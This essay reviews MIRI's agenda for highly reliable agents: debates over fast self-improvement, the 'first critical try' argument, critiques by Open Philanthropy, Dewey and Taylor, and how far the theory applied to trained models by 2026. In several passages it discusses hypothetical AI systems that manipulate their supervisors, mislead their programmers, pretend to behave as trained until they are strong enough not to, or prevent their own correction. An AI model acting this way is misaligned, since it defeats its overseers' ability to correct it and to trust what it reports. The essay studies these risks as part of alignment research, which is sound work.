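The stronger version of the assumption was familiar at MIRI long before the agenda. In his 1965 article, Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. That sentence includes the self-improvement loop, the importance of the first machine and the need for it to cooperate.

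In a 2008 book chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, Yudkowsky added that an AI might become more intelligent extremely fast. He compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, where a tiny difference in how many further fissions each one causes determines whether the reaction dies out or grows. He also thought that the first AI to reach such a threshold could decide the outcome for everyone. Soares and Fallenstein cite this chapter twice, both times for the danger of badly designed systems, not for the speed of improvement.

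The agenda makes similarly limited use of Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), citing them only for the claim that a superintelligence could develop tools and strategies that give it extraordinary power. *Intelligence Explosion* begins with a chain of events in which human-level AI leads "fairly rapidly" to systems far more capable than humanity as a whole, but the agenda's own statements do not depend on this fast scenario.

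MIRI did not publicly commit to a single view. In 2013 it published *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, a book in which Yudkowsky argued with the economist Robin Hanson about a sudden local intelligence explosion, or "foom". Hanson thought improvements would spread through an economy of competing developers, so no single project would leave the others behind.

MIRI's April 2013 strategy implies a powerful system, but not necessarily one that improves quickly. MIRI described its self-improving "Friendly AI" as a promising way to reduce the risks from AI "and all other catastrophic risks". A system could protect people from every kind of catastrophe only if it had great influence over the world. But MIRI's practical reasons for choosing mathematics that year apply whether AI improves quickly or slowly.

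### The argument of October 2013

Yudkowsky relied on the stronger assumption in his conversation with Karnofsky, Steinhardt and Amodei. He expected each self-modification to be a "potentially critical failure", and he thought a system's circumstances would change so much when it became superintelligent that earlier tests would not carry over.

He accepted ordinary statistics where they apply. If somebody draws 1,000 balls from a barrel without finding a bad one, the next draw from the same barrel is very probably safe. But the first use of a system in the real world is not a draw from the same barrel as the 10,000 successful simulations before it. Muehlhauser compared aligning a superintelligence to sending a probe to Mars, where engineers combine tests, proofs and spare hardware because failure is so expensive. Yudkowsky thought alignment would be harder, since a Mars probe does not modify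 itself.

He also said he would be much more optimistic about civilisation's ability to cope if AI caused a series of disasters of gradually increasing size, which people could plot on charts. He did not expect this, because he thought the problems typical of a superintelligence would appear only after a system had gone "foom". He expected commercial AI systems to remain well below human levels of abstraction until then.

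Karnofsky objected that everyone had for some time been assuming there would be a moment when people give an AI its utility function and "hit go". He doubted this moment would come, and thought that if it did, there would be many opportunities for testing and discovery first. The philosophical problems Yudkowsky raised would still need solving, but Karnofsky thought the right laboratory for them was one where researchers could "poke" an AI, and that nobody had such a laboratory in 2013.

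Yudkowsky found it plausible that people would reach an interim stage in which they roughly knew what goal a system should have but were unsure of achieving it on the "first shot". They might then weaken the design and keep people involved in its decisions, so a launch would not have to be final. He wanted them to use whatever abilities the resulting system gave them to leave that stage, not to reshape the world. He was much more sceptical of people who hoped human supervision would let them avoid the basic problem. As Steinhardt pointed out, "use humans to supervise the AI" was not yet a concrete plan.

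Amodei then suggested that supervision would be safer if a system kept very little information from one use to the next, because it would have fewer opportunities to manipulate its users over a long period. Yudkowsky answered with the example of people who ask a system to design an aircraft wing, erase its memory, and then ask it to design the rest of the plane around that wing. Erasing the memory would remove any plan the system had stored, but whatever led it to manipulate them while it was designing the wing would lead it to do so again.

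Steinhardt disputed that designers had to build in safety from the ground up. He thought that the more technical work people did on safety, the later in development they could add it. Yudkowsky thought that designers might reuse parts of a large improvised system in a safe one, but probably couldn't put a safe design on top of the whole system. They disagreed about whether people could repair a system they had already built, which the agenda left as an open research problem.

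Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, published a few months before the agenda, ranked the possibilities without putting numbers on them. According to GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), Bostrom thought a fast or medium transition to superintelligence was more likely than a slow one, but did not rule out a slow one. He argued that the first superintelligence might gain a decisive advantage and shape the future of life that began on Earth.

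GiveWell was highly uncertain how fast AI would improve. It cited chess programs as an example of slow progress, since they took decades to go from competing with the best few tens of thousands of human players to beating all of them. It also reported that a panel of AI researchers in 2008 and 2009 was sceptical about an intelligence explosion. But it thought that a system that learned from experience and ran much faster than a person might change too quickly for people to manage by trial and error.

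### The assumption made explicit

Soares's slides *Fundamental Difficulties in Aligning Advanced AI*, adapted from a talk by Yudkowsky, were more direct about correction than the agenda had been. He compared alignment to building a space probe, because if something goes wrong the system may be "high and out of reach". He also compared it to building rockets, where stresses break things that survive ordinary engineering. One of the slides' four key propositions was that there are potential ways for a system to gain greatly in cognitive power and strategic options, but Soares did not say how quickly this could happen.

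Yudkowsky stated the one-attempt assumption explicitly in June 2022, in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*. He wrote that people would have to align an AI on the "first critical try" at a dangerous level of intelligence, because failure at that level would kill everyone. He did not think alignment was impossible in principle. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe the same problem as a gap between before and after an AI is strong enough to kill everyone. People can learn from an AI's failures before that point, but what they learn has to work after it.

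The 2022 argument depends on fewer of the six claims than the scenario of a single self-improving program does. It allows for many laboratories, a slow rise in ability, and AIs that play no part in designing other AIs. It assumes only that people cannot undo a failure above some level of ability, and that evidence from below that level does not settle what happens above it. Yudkowsky also expected rapid gains in ability, which would make the gap between the two harder to cross, but a system that improved slowly could reach the same level. Critics who show that AI progress is gradual therefore answer the foom scenario but not the 2022 argument.

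### What each topic loses without each claim

The agenda's four topics on reliable agents depend on these claims to different degrees. If people never build an initial system that goes on to create a superintelligence, most of the reason to study Vingean reflection disappears. An agent would still have to trust its own later decisions, but it would not have to approve a much more capable successor. The case for studying realistic world-models, decision theory and logical uncertainty would not weaken. These topics might even become more urgent, since people who had to specify a superintelligence directly could not leave any of the work to an earlier machine.

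The agenda's case depends less on an intelligence explosion than its original wording suggests. The problem of Vingean reflection arises with a single successor that is too capable for its maker to predict. An explosion would require the reasoning to be more reliable, because a small chance of error at each step adds up over a billion steps but stays small over three.

None of the four topics depends on there being a single decisive project, and the case for decision theory is stronger without one. Rival AI systems could face the dilemmas and threats that the theory is about, while a system that dominates the world has few equals to bargain with.

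A fast transition is a stronger reason to start research early than to choose any particular topic. Suppose people need three months to examine a new system. If the first generation takes 12 months to build its successor and each later generation takes half as long as the one before, the first four intervals are 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and the sixth lasts about 11 days. People can finish their examination only in the first three. If every generation takes six months, they can examine them all and could work out some of the theory as they go, though they would still need to know what to look for.

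The claim about correction is the one that all four topics need. If people could always repair a running system at little cost, they could deal with most of the problems as they arose:

- When a system's model of the world changed, its programmers could find carbon atoms in the new model and connect the goal to them again.
- If it paid a blackmailer, they could add a rule against paying.
- They could compare its estimates about unfinished calculations with the results and adjust its confidence.
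- They could inspect each successor and discard the bad ones.

Theory would help with all of this but would not have to come first, except for mistakes that nobody notices, such as a wrong estimate in a calculation that nobody finishes. A reader who rejects the foom scenario but accepts that a very capable system might prevent its own correction still has a reason to work on all four topics.

### Self-improvement in 2026

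By the autumn of 2026, several of the six claims described AI development poorly. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others were competing, and none was far ahead of the others. They released systems in stages. In September 2026, for instance, OpenAI offered its new model to a limited set of organisations before a wider release (*GPT-6 Astra*).

The evidence was more favorable to the claim about an initial system. Anthropic reported in September 2026, in a post on measuring the pace of AI development, that its Claude models "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. The models worked under human supervision, and Anthropic noted that it had used its own models to produce the ratings. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) claims that the company has a system able to carry out well-defined research tasks lasting a few days, while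 "people still set our research priorities". Both companies were measuring their own products, so their figures need more caution than an outside measurement would.

The figures do not show whether the loop is explosive. If the 26% of the work that Claude led took no time and the rest went on at its old speed, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be larger, because Claude also helped with work it did not lead, and the share it led rose quickly, from almost nothing to a quarter in six months. But the share of the work that AI does is different from *k*, the amount of further improvement that each improvement makes possible. A company could hand over most of its research to AI and still find each advance harder than the last.

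The outcome also did not depend entirely on the AI systems' reasoning. When Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Opus 4.8, people still set the task and could discard the result. This is closer to the interim stage Yudkowsky described in 2013 than to a launch. His main mistake was expecting commercial systems to stay well below human levels of abstraction until a sudden jump. Companies were selling systems that could discuss ethics and help with research, so people could study many more of the relevant problems in advance than he had expected.

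Developers in 2026 could also retrain a model that behaved badly, or withdraw it. This is evidence that AI systems can be corrected after launch, but only for systems that cannot effectively prevent correction. Soares and Fallenstein made the same distinction in 2014. Each new generation of systems gives developers another chance to learn how correction fails, as long as they can still stop the system they are studying.

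## Whether the theory could apply to machine-learned systems

The systems that developers were retraining and withdrawing in 2026 were neural networks, which acquire their behaviour in training. MIRI's theory is about agents with an explicit goal, explicit probabilities and a definite procedure for choosing actions. A reader can accept everything Soares and Fallenstein wrote about the danger of superintelligence and still doubt that such a theory would help make a neural network safe. Open Philanthropy, which recommends large charitable grants, looked into whether it would in 2016, to decide how much money MIRI should get.

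### Open Philanthropy's review of 2016

MIRI sent Open Philanthropy five results from the previous 18 months that it thought particularly noteworthy. Four were about logical uncertainty, and the fifth was Fallenstein and Kumar's work on software that reasons about its own proofs. Open Philanthropy had asked for a selection that favoured newer staff, because it wanted to know what MIRI would achieve if it hired more people.

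Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers were Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Two of them reviewed each of the four results that MIRI had put in writing, and seven computer science professors and a graduate student wrote outside reviews. MIRI still wanted to keep the fifth result, logical induction, confidential. Only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, Open Philanthropy's programme officer for AI risk, reviewed it, after a presentation. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand how the research was supposed to make AI safer.

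Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made relatively limited progress and that the agenda had little potential to reduce the risks of advanced AI, compared with other research Open Philanthropy might support. It called this judgement about potential "particularly tentative", and some advisers thought versions of the research could be very valuable if pursued effectively. Christiano, who had thought about these topics the longest, tended to be the most optimistic.

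The advisers agreed most strongly that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning (training neural networks with many layers) led within 20 years to transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. That outcome looked much more likely in 2026 than in 2016.

Reviewers found most of the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive, with Fallenstein and Kumar's paper as the main exception. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress, because they would not have enough time to talk with its researchers. If MIRI was right, the unfavorable reviews are weak evidence about the quality of the work, but outsiders also had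 no good way to judge it.

The review covered less of the agenda than a reader might infer from its conclusions. None of the five results was about decision theory, and MIRI had done too little of its new machine learning work for Open Philanthropy to examine it closely. Open Philanthropy therefore judged relevance largely from conversations and the advisers' knowledge of the field.

Open Philanthropy recommended a $500,000 grant, although it would have recommended about $1.5 million a year for two years if it had wanted MIRI to grow as fast as possible. MIRI (2016) said the $500,000 was still its largest grant to date. In 2017, Open Philanthropy announced another $3.75 million over three years, but said that MIRI's approach had not convinced it in 2016 (*Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017*).

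### Why Dewey put the chance at 10%

Dewey published his own assessment of highly reliable agent design in 2017. He and his colleagues had spent more than 100 hours trying to write a detailed case for the research, but their more detailed versions did not persuade them or capture MIRI's views very well. He settled on a simpler one:

1. Advanced AI will have a huge effect on the world, and there are many plausible systems that people could not stop or correct once they became capable enough.
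2. Designers who have no satisfying account of how a system should reason and decide will probably make many mistakes.
3. Even minor mistakes in the design are likely to make the system catastrophically misaligned.
4. So without such an account, designers will probably cause a catastrophe.

Dewey agreed that AIXI and causal decision theory were unsatisfying, and that people should be very worried about an advanced system if they had no description of how it worked that gave them confidence in it. But he doubted that MIRI's kind of theory would provide such a description.

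Dewey estimated about a 20% chance that a mature version of the theory would significantly help people build aligned systems when advanced AI first became possible, assuming they did relatively little other alignment research. When he allowed for other research, his estimate fell to about 10%. So in about half the cases where the theory would have helped, he expected other work to make it unnecessary. These are rough personal judgements, and he thought it very likely that some parts of his assessment were wrong.

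His main reason was that he had looked for cases where somebody had used a complete set of axioms about reasoning to predict, explain or fix a problem in a real AI system, and found none. The closest work to MIRI's was Solomonoff induction and AIXI, which seemed to have had little practical use, although two accomplished machine learning researchers told him that AIXI had inspired them.

He also thought the theory's concepts might not fit the systems people would build. For example, someone could describe a recurrent neural network, which reads a sequence one item at a time and predicts the next, as a rough approximation of Solomonoff's predictor. But the network has no weighted list of programs for an engineer to inspect when it predicts badly, so the description might be correct and still not help explain why the network fails.

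Even a formal account that fit machine-learned systems might lose its value when engineers approximated it. For example, a fast program that only resembles a logical inductor could have prices that traders can exploit, and then none of the theorems would apply to it.

Few AI researchers had taken up the research, and Dewey counted this against it. He saw a weakness in this argument, since few philosophers had taken up MIRI's decision theory either, though he thought it was a real step forward in philosophy. MIRI worked outside universities and wrote in an unusual style, which might explain both. But AI researchers had shown much more interest in MIRI's work on value specification and corrigibility, so he doubted that style was the whole explanation.

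### Learning to reason from people

Dewey's preferred alternative drew heavily on Christiano's work. Designers would train a system directly to reason in ways that match human demonstrations or that people approve of, so it could reach a harmful decision only through a series of steps that people endorsed. The system would also learn to recognize unfamiliar situations, so that it could check with people or act more cautiously.

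The system would not need a perfect model of human judgement. Even a vague understanding of people is enough to guess that they would not approve of being killed and would want to be asked when the system was unsure. Christiano argued that a system that started out roughly right would keep asking for guidance and gradually improve.

Approving each step is weaker protection than it may seem. If people wrongly approve one step in 10,000, a decision that takes 1,000 steps has about a 10% chance of containing at least one bad step. Most such mistakes would be harmless, but a capable system could find the ones that serve its purposes. Dewey acknowledged that learned rules of reasoning might make a system far more powerful than people much harder to align, and that parts of MIRI's theory might be necessary after all.

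He expected early failures to reveal this. If a lack of theory caused many unforeseen problems, he thought at least some would probably appear in weaker systems, where researchers could notice them and work out which theory was missing. He accepted that some failures would not appear early, such as when a system stops behaving well only once it is strong enough to do so.

Dewey was right about which method would fit the AI systems of the following years. Developers of language models relied on human judgement rather than on axioms about rational agents. But they mostly collected ratings of the models' answers, which give people less control than Dewey's proposal because a model can reach an approved answer by reasoning that nobody would approve.

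### What Soares answered

Soares replied in the comments that Dewey's reconstruction was a decent summary, but he reworded the third step. He thought many mistakes that seem small early in the design process could make a system extremely difficult to align later.

He gave an example from the early 1970s, when the designers of the C programming language chose to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length. A program that misses the marker can carry on into memory that holds something else, and decades later this was still a major source of security flaws.

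Soares did not think the code of a generally intelligent system had to be free of bugs or proven safe. He thought the most likely result of a serious flaw was that the system would not work. Another likely result was that it would be obviously misaligned, so its developers would know not to use it but not how to fix it. They would then need the theory to finish the project, even if nobody had launched anything dangerous.

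He thought AIXI had little influence because it combined ideas the field was already using, such as preferring simple hypotheses and searching a tree of possible moves, and so had little to add. He considered probability theory a better precedent, because researchers use it to justify and compare learning methods without expecting a neural network to calculate exact probabilities. He expected a good theory of logical uncertainty to be useful in a similar way. This answers the objection that the theory must describe a network exactly, but not Dewey's complaint that nobody had yet used the theory like this.

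When Dewey asked for examples of failures that the research would prevent, Soares listed several that MIRI had in mind. A system might push towards extreme solutions, have a goal that matches the intended one only while the system is weak, or have reasons to mislead its programmers. But he said there was usually no simple link between a particular research problem and a particular failure, because the research was meant to improve understanding of such systems in general.

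Soares's case is difficult to test because it rests on a broad claim about general understanding. Even if designers could fix every listed failure in a trained model without the theory, he could reasonably say that he had expected a broader benefit. Researchers would need much longer to refute that claim than to refute a claim that a particular failure requires a theory of logical counterfactuals.

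The two men may have disagreed more about whether to accept neural networks than about the networks themselves. MIRI thought that people could align only a small share of the possible designs for smarter-than-human systems, and it wanted to steer developers towards those designs. If developers had switched to designs built on the theory, it would not have mattered that the theory did not fit the networks of 2017, but by 2026 they had not switched.

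### Where the reasoning takes place

Jessica Taylor, who led MIRI's machine learning agenda, explained the worry about learned systems more exactly. MIRI's *February 2017 Newsletter* (2017) announced her write-up of the main motivations for highly reliable agent design. Her explanation depends on distinguishing top-level reasoning, which a system does in a way its designers understand, from subsystem reasoning, which the top level produces without the designers understanding how it works.

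Taylor's first example is AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. In training, it played against itself, and gradient descent adjusted the numbers in its networks a little at a time to reduce errors. During a game, it explored a tree of possible moves and spent most of its time on the promising branches. These procedures are top-level reasoning because the designers understood them.

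AlphaGo also had a policy network, which suggested moves worth exploring, using a rule that nobody wrote. Whatever happens inside the network is subsystem reasoning. It may include something like predicting what a move leads to, but the designers could not point to the part that does so.

In AlphaGo, the search and the self-play explain most of the program's success. Taylor was worried about systems in which the subsystem does most of the important reasoning. Her argument concerns "consequentialist" reasoning, which means choosing actions by predicting their effects, as people do when they carry out a plan that takes years:

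1. The first AI systems powerful enough to decide how the arrival of advanced AI turns out will be good at consequentialist reasoning.
2. If AI develops as usual, designers will not know how to put good consequentialist reasoning at the top level.
3. So these systems will do it in subsystems that nobody understands.
4. The reasoning in these subsystems will probably come with a goal that is, in effect, random.
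5. So the systems will have goals that conflict with human interests, and the result will be a catastrophe.

Taylor thought this could happen even to Solomonoff's predictor, whose top-level reasoning is about as clear as any. Its hypotheses include every program, so some simulate whole worlds with intelligent inhabitants. These inhabitants could work out that somebody was using their world to make predictions, predict accurately until their program had most of the weight, and then change their predictions to get something they wanted. The designers would then not understand the reasoning that controlled the predictor, even though they understood every line of its code.

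### How far Taylor's argument reaches

MIRI responded by trying to find out how good consequentialist reasoning works, so that designers could build it at the top level. Soares commented that he did not think people needed this understanding to build a highly capable system. He said he would be less worried if they did, because then nobody could build a dangerous system without knowing how it reasoned.

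Taylor described three other ways to avoid the problem. People could do the long-term planning themselves and use AI systems only as tools. They could hope that ordinary progress would keep the top level in control, as in AlphaGo. Or they could try to align systems whose best reasoning happens in a subsystem, which was the aim of Christiano's research.

She also admitted that nobody had given a clean argument for studying consequentialist reasoning through topics such as decision theory. Researchers could instead study how to train a learner that predicts the effects of its actions. She thought the choice of topics rested mostly on intuitions that were hard to defend explicitly. So someone can accept all five steps and still have no particular reason to work on the 2014 agenda's problems.

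Owen Cotton-Barratt, whose conversation with Taylor had led to her explanation, was most sceptical of the first step. He expected the first systems with decisive power to reason about consequences only within certain fields, much as AlphaGo considers the consequences of moves but does not model the physical world. He was also unsure about the fourth step, since training might favour goals close to the intended ones. Someone replied that training would not favour such goals much, because agents with very different final goals have similar reasons to do well in training.

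Taylor's second and third steps describe language models well. Designers understand how gradient descent trains such a model, but they only partly understand the network that does the planning when the model plans a piece of research. The fourth step has less support so far. Developers get roughly the behaviour they train for, and typical faults such as sycophancy are close to what they asked for. The fourth step could still hold for more capable systems, which might only pretend to behave as trained.

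MIRI responded by changing its theory. According to MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), three of its researchers were studying how misaligned agents could arise inside procedures like Solomonoff induction. MIRI's *2017 in Review* (2018) describes how Scott Garrabrant then reorganised the agenda into decision theory, embedded world-models, robust delegation and a new topic, subsystem alignment. This change made the theory more relevant to learned systems, because a trained network is an obvious place for an unintended goal to arise.

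### Which arguments need a precise theory

By 2020 people had defended the research in so many ways that critics and supporters were often discussing different claims. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, sorted the defences into four arguments, building on a list Rice had posted online two years earlier.

| Argument | What the research would have to produce | Needs a precise theory? |
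|---|---|---|
| Incidental utility | Some knowledge that is useful for safety | No |
| Deconfusion | Much clearer concepts of agents, reasoning and counterfactuals | No |
| Precise specification | A theory exact enough to design at least one system that people can trust | Yes |
| Prediction | A theory exact enough to forecast the behaviour of any AI system | Yes |

Incidental utility is the easiest argument to defend, because it doesn't depend on a comparison with other research. Each of the other three arguments implies that people cannot align advanced AI without this work. Supporters of deconfusion compare the situation to planning a Moon landing before anyone had invented calculus. Their argument doesn't require a finished theory, because clearer concepts would make it easier for engineers to notice and explain faults.

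Rice and Manheim call a theory precise if other theories can build on it at two or more further levels. In economics, for instance, a precise theory of personal preferences would support a theory of markets, which would in turn support a theory of inflation and recessions. An imprecise theory is useful close to its subject but becomes unreliable when people try to build on it.

A theory of ideal agents can affect a finished AI system only indirectly, through at least the design of learning methods. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued that MIRI's theories would always be too imprecise to be useful when applied so indirectly. If he is right, the deconfusion argument fails along with the two more ambitious ones. But in a comment on Rice's list, he made an exception for ideas that are directly about safety. He thought it was important, for example, that people had thought clearly about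 the belief that "we could just unplug" a dangerous AI. That belief is about finished systems, so the thinking applies to them without a chain of theories in between.

Another reader disputed the definition. He argued that every additional level loses some accuracy, and that a precise theory is better because people can work out how much accuracy they have lost. His argument fits the problem with neural networks well. An engineer could safely use a rough theory of a network if it came with a reliable estimate of its error, but MIRI's theory had no such estimate.

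Only the prediction argument implies a theory that could be applied directly to an existing network. Rice and Manheim found no MIRI researcher who had made this argument, although some critics seemed to think MIRI relied on it. John Wentworth, an independent researcher, did make it. He compared the theory he wanted to statistical mechanics, which lets physicists predict the temperature and pressure of a gas without tracking every particle. A neural network's adjustable numbers would correspond to the particles, and the theory would provide quantities like temperature, such as the network's goals.

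One objection comes from a theorem that the logician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. It shows that no general method can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given property. But the theorem does not rule out a theory that covers only the networks developers train, which would be enough.

### From a provable method to a practical one

Another comment on Rice's list explains how a theory could help with learned systems without describing them exactly. Researchers would first define alignment mathematically. They would then prove that some impractical algorithm is aligned, design a practical one by analogy, and use experiments and informal arguments to check that it behaves almost as well.

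Machine learning has a precedent for the last three steps. In a method called Q-learning, a program keeps a table with one number for every combination of a situation and an action. The number, Q, estimates how much reward the program will eventually collect if it takes that action and acts well afterwards. After each action, the program corrects the estimate:

new Q = old Q + α × (reward + γ × best Q in the next situation − old Q)

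The number α controls the size of the correction, and γ makes later rewards count for less than immediate ones. Suppose the old estimate is 2, the reward is 1, the best estimate in the next situation is 4, α is 0.5 and γ is 0.9. The program calculates a new value of 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6 and moves its old estimate halfway toward it, from 2 to 3.3. The program's table provably converges to the correct values if it tries every action in every situation often enough and makes its corrections smaller at a suitable rate.

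This does not work for video games, because there are too many possible screens to list. DeepMind's Atari program therefore used deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates Q from the pixels. Nobody had a comparable proof for the network, but it played many of the games well. The designers knew what its outputs were supposed to mean, which helped them decide how to train it and what to check.

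The precedent supports Soares's view that a theory can guide the design of a system it does not fully describe. It also illustrates Dewey's worry, since the designers lost the proof when they replaced the table. A game-playing program does not need a proof, but MIRI wanted much stronger assurance for a superintelligence. Alignment researchers also had no agreed mathematical definition to start from.

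### MIRI's agenda for machine learning

In July 2016 MIRI published *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* and said it would spend about half its research time on this new agenda. It expected the new work to help most if advanced AI came relatively soon and developed fairly directly from the machine learning of the day. The 2014 agenda made fewer assumptions about when or how advanced AI would arrive.

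| Topic | Question |
|---|---|
| Ambiguity identification | How can a system notice that its training examples do not settle a new case? |
| Human imitation | How can a system learn to do difficult tasks the way people do them? |
| Informed oversight | How can a system act so that a supervisor is better able to judge its work? |
| Environmental goals | How can a system pursue goals about the world, and not about its own sensor readings? |
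| Conservative concepts | How can a system learn a concept that leaves out strange borderline cases? |
| Impact measures | What would give a system a reason to avoid side effects? |
| Mild optimisation | How can a system stop once it has done well enough? |
| Averting instrumental incentives | How can designers remove a system's usual reasons to deceive people or compete for resources? |

Work on the first three topics would make systems safer by giving them less autonomy. The other five address cases where people cannot supervise every decision. MIRI gives the example of a cooking robot with an almost empty fridge that must decide whether to cook the cat. A robot that identifies ambiguity would detect that it is unclear whether cats are food, and would ask. A robot with conservative concepts would assume that cats are not food, because wrongly excluding a food does less harm than wrongly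 including something else. MIRI did not know how to define conservative concepts formally.

Some topics in MIRI's new agenda are old ones in a new form. The search for environmental goals, for example, is the diamond problem restated for learning systems. But MIRI chose its problems differently this time. The 2014 agenda had begun with the long-term problems that people understood least. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Amodei and colleagues published the same summer as the new agenda, began with the problems easiest to study in existing systems. MIRI placed the new agenda between the two.

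In August, MIRI (2016) listed five researchers for the machine learning agenda, including Taylor and Stuart Armstrong, and expected modest progress from them. Their progress was disappointing. On a scale from 1 (limited) to 5 (sizable), MIRI rated its 2016 work a 5 for logical uncertainty and naturalized induction, but only a 1 for error tolerance and a 2 for value specification, the two areas that covered most of the machine learning agenda.

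In 2017 the researchers on MIRI's machine-learning agenda moved to other projects, and MIRI reduced its focus on the work. It still considered the problems highly important but had found them "less obviously tractable" than its other research. This weakens the idea that MIRI could have made faster progress in 2014 just by choosing machine learning, though the difficulty may also have been due to timing or MIRI's strengths. Language models that could follow instructions in plain English did not yet exist, and Open Philanthropy had noted that only one of MIRI's researchers had much practical experience of machine learning.

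MIRI turned to new research that involved more programming and kept much of it private. After several years of looking for other options, it had lost enough confidence in its research by 2024 to make policy and communications its top priority.

### Use of the theory on trained models by 2026

Other people have continued the theoretical work. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, a survey of research programmes, and the accompanying table by Shallow Review describe several lines of work that roughly correspond to topics in the 2014 agenda.

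| Topic in the 2014 agenda | Closest research in 2025 | Estimated full-time staff |
|---|---|---|
| Decision theory | Agent foundations | No estimate |
| Vingean reflection | Tiling agents | 1–10 |
| Realistic world-models, including ontology identification | Natural abstractions | 1–10 |
| Realistic world-models, including ontology identification | Learning-theoretic agenda | 3 |
| Corrigibility | Behaviour alignment theory | 1–10 |
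| Corrigibility | Other work on corrigibility | 1–10 |

For comparison, the same table gives an estimate of 100 to 200 people trying to work out how trained networks compute their answers. Abram Demski, the lead researcher on *Understanding Trust*, is listed under both agent foundations and tiling agents. Wentworth works on natural abstractions. Vanessa Kosoy, a former contributor to MIRI's work on logical uncertainty, leads the learning-theoretic agenda. Her funders include the British government's AI Security Institute and Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy.

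Researchers have used some of the theory to study trained models. Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues compiled a set of questions that test how a model reasons about Newcomb-like problems, in which somebody has predicted the agent's choice or reasons the same way the agent does, as in a prisoner's dilemma against a copy. A developer can use the answers to judge whether a model would cooperate with copies of itself or give in to a blackmailer who can predict it. But the model's answers to written questions may differ from what it does when it acts.

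Corrigibility has come closest to practical use, through the shutdown tests on language models. Soares and colleagues' 2015 definition is useful for these tests because an experimenter can look for resistance and manipulation in any system, whatever its internal design. The definition does not require a utility function, although their mathematical analysis did.

Several topics from MIRI's second agenda have become ordinary research on trained models. Shallow Review lists 10 to 50 people working on mild optimisation, with Google DeepMind as a funder. Informed oversight, which MIRI described as roughly similar to scalable oversight in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, resembles later work on how weaker models can supervise stronger ones. So the research that MIRI gave up within about a year was easier to connect to language models than the research it kept.

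The central results about highly reliable agents have not been put to comparable use. Logical inductors are still too slow to run, the proof-based version of updateless decision theory is not a program, and Demski and colleagues' theorems apply to highly simplified agents. The recent agent foundations work listed in the survey is mostly proofs and essays. Chen and colleagues' automated researchers reduced faults in trained models without using any of these results.

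Ontology identification is a special case because the problem has remained more relevant than MIRI's approach to it. Soares wanted a world-model in which designers could identify what represented carbon. Many researchers now run experiments to find patterns of activity in trained networks that correspond to concepts such as deception, and use those patterns to check what a model is doing. Wentworth's work on natural abstractions is meant to explain why different minds should arrive at the same concepts. Such an explanation would give researchers a reason to expect a pattern to mean the same thing in a more capable system.

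Other theorists start from the trained network instead of an ideal agent. Jacob Hilton and others work on heuristic explanations, which are arguments about how a network computes its outputs. They want these to predict the network's behaviour at least as accurately as running it on many samples. This would be most valuable for failures so rare that ruling them out by sampling would take billions of trials. The survey presents such explanations as a goal researchers have not yet reached, and cites David Matolcsi's account of the obstacles. With such a theory, developers could get some of the assurance that Soares and Fallenstein wanted without first settling what an ideal agent would do.
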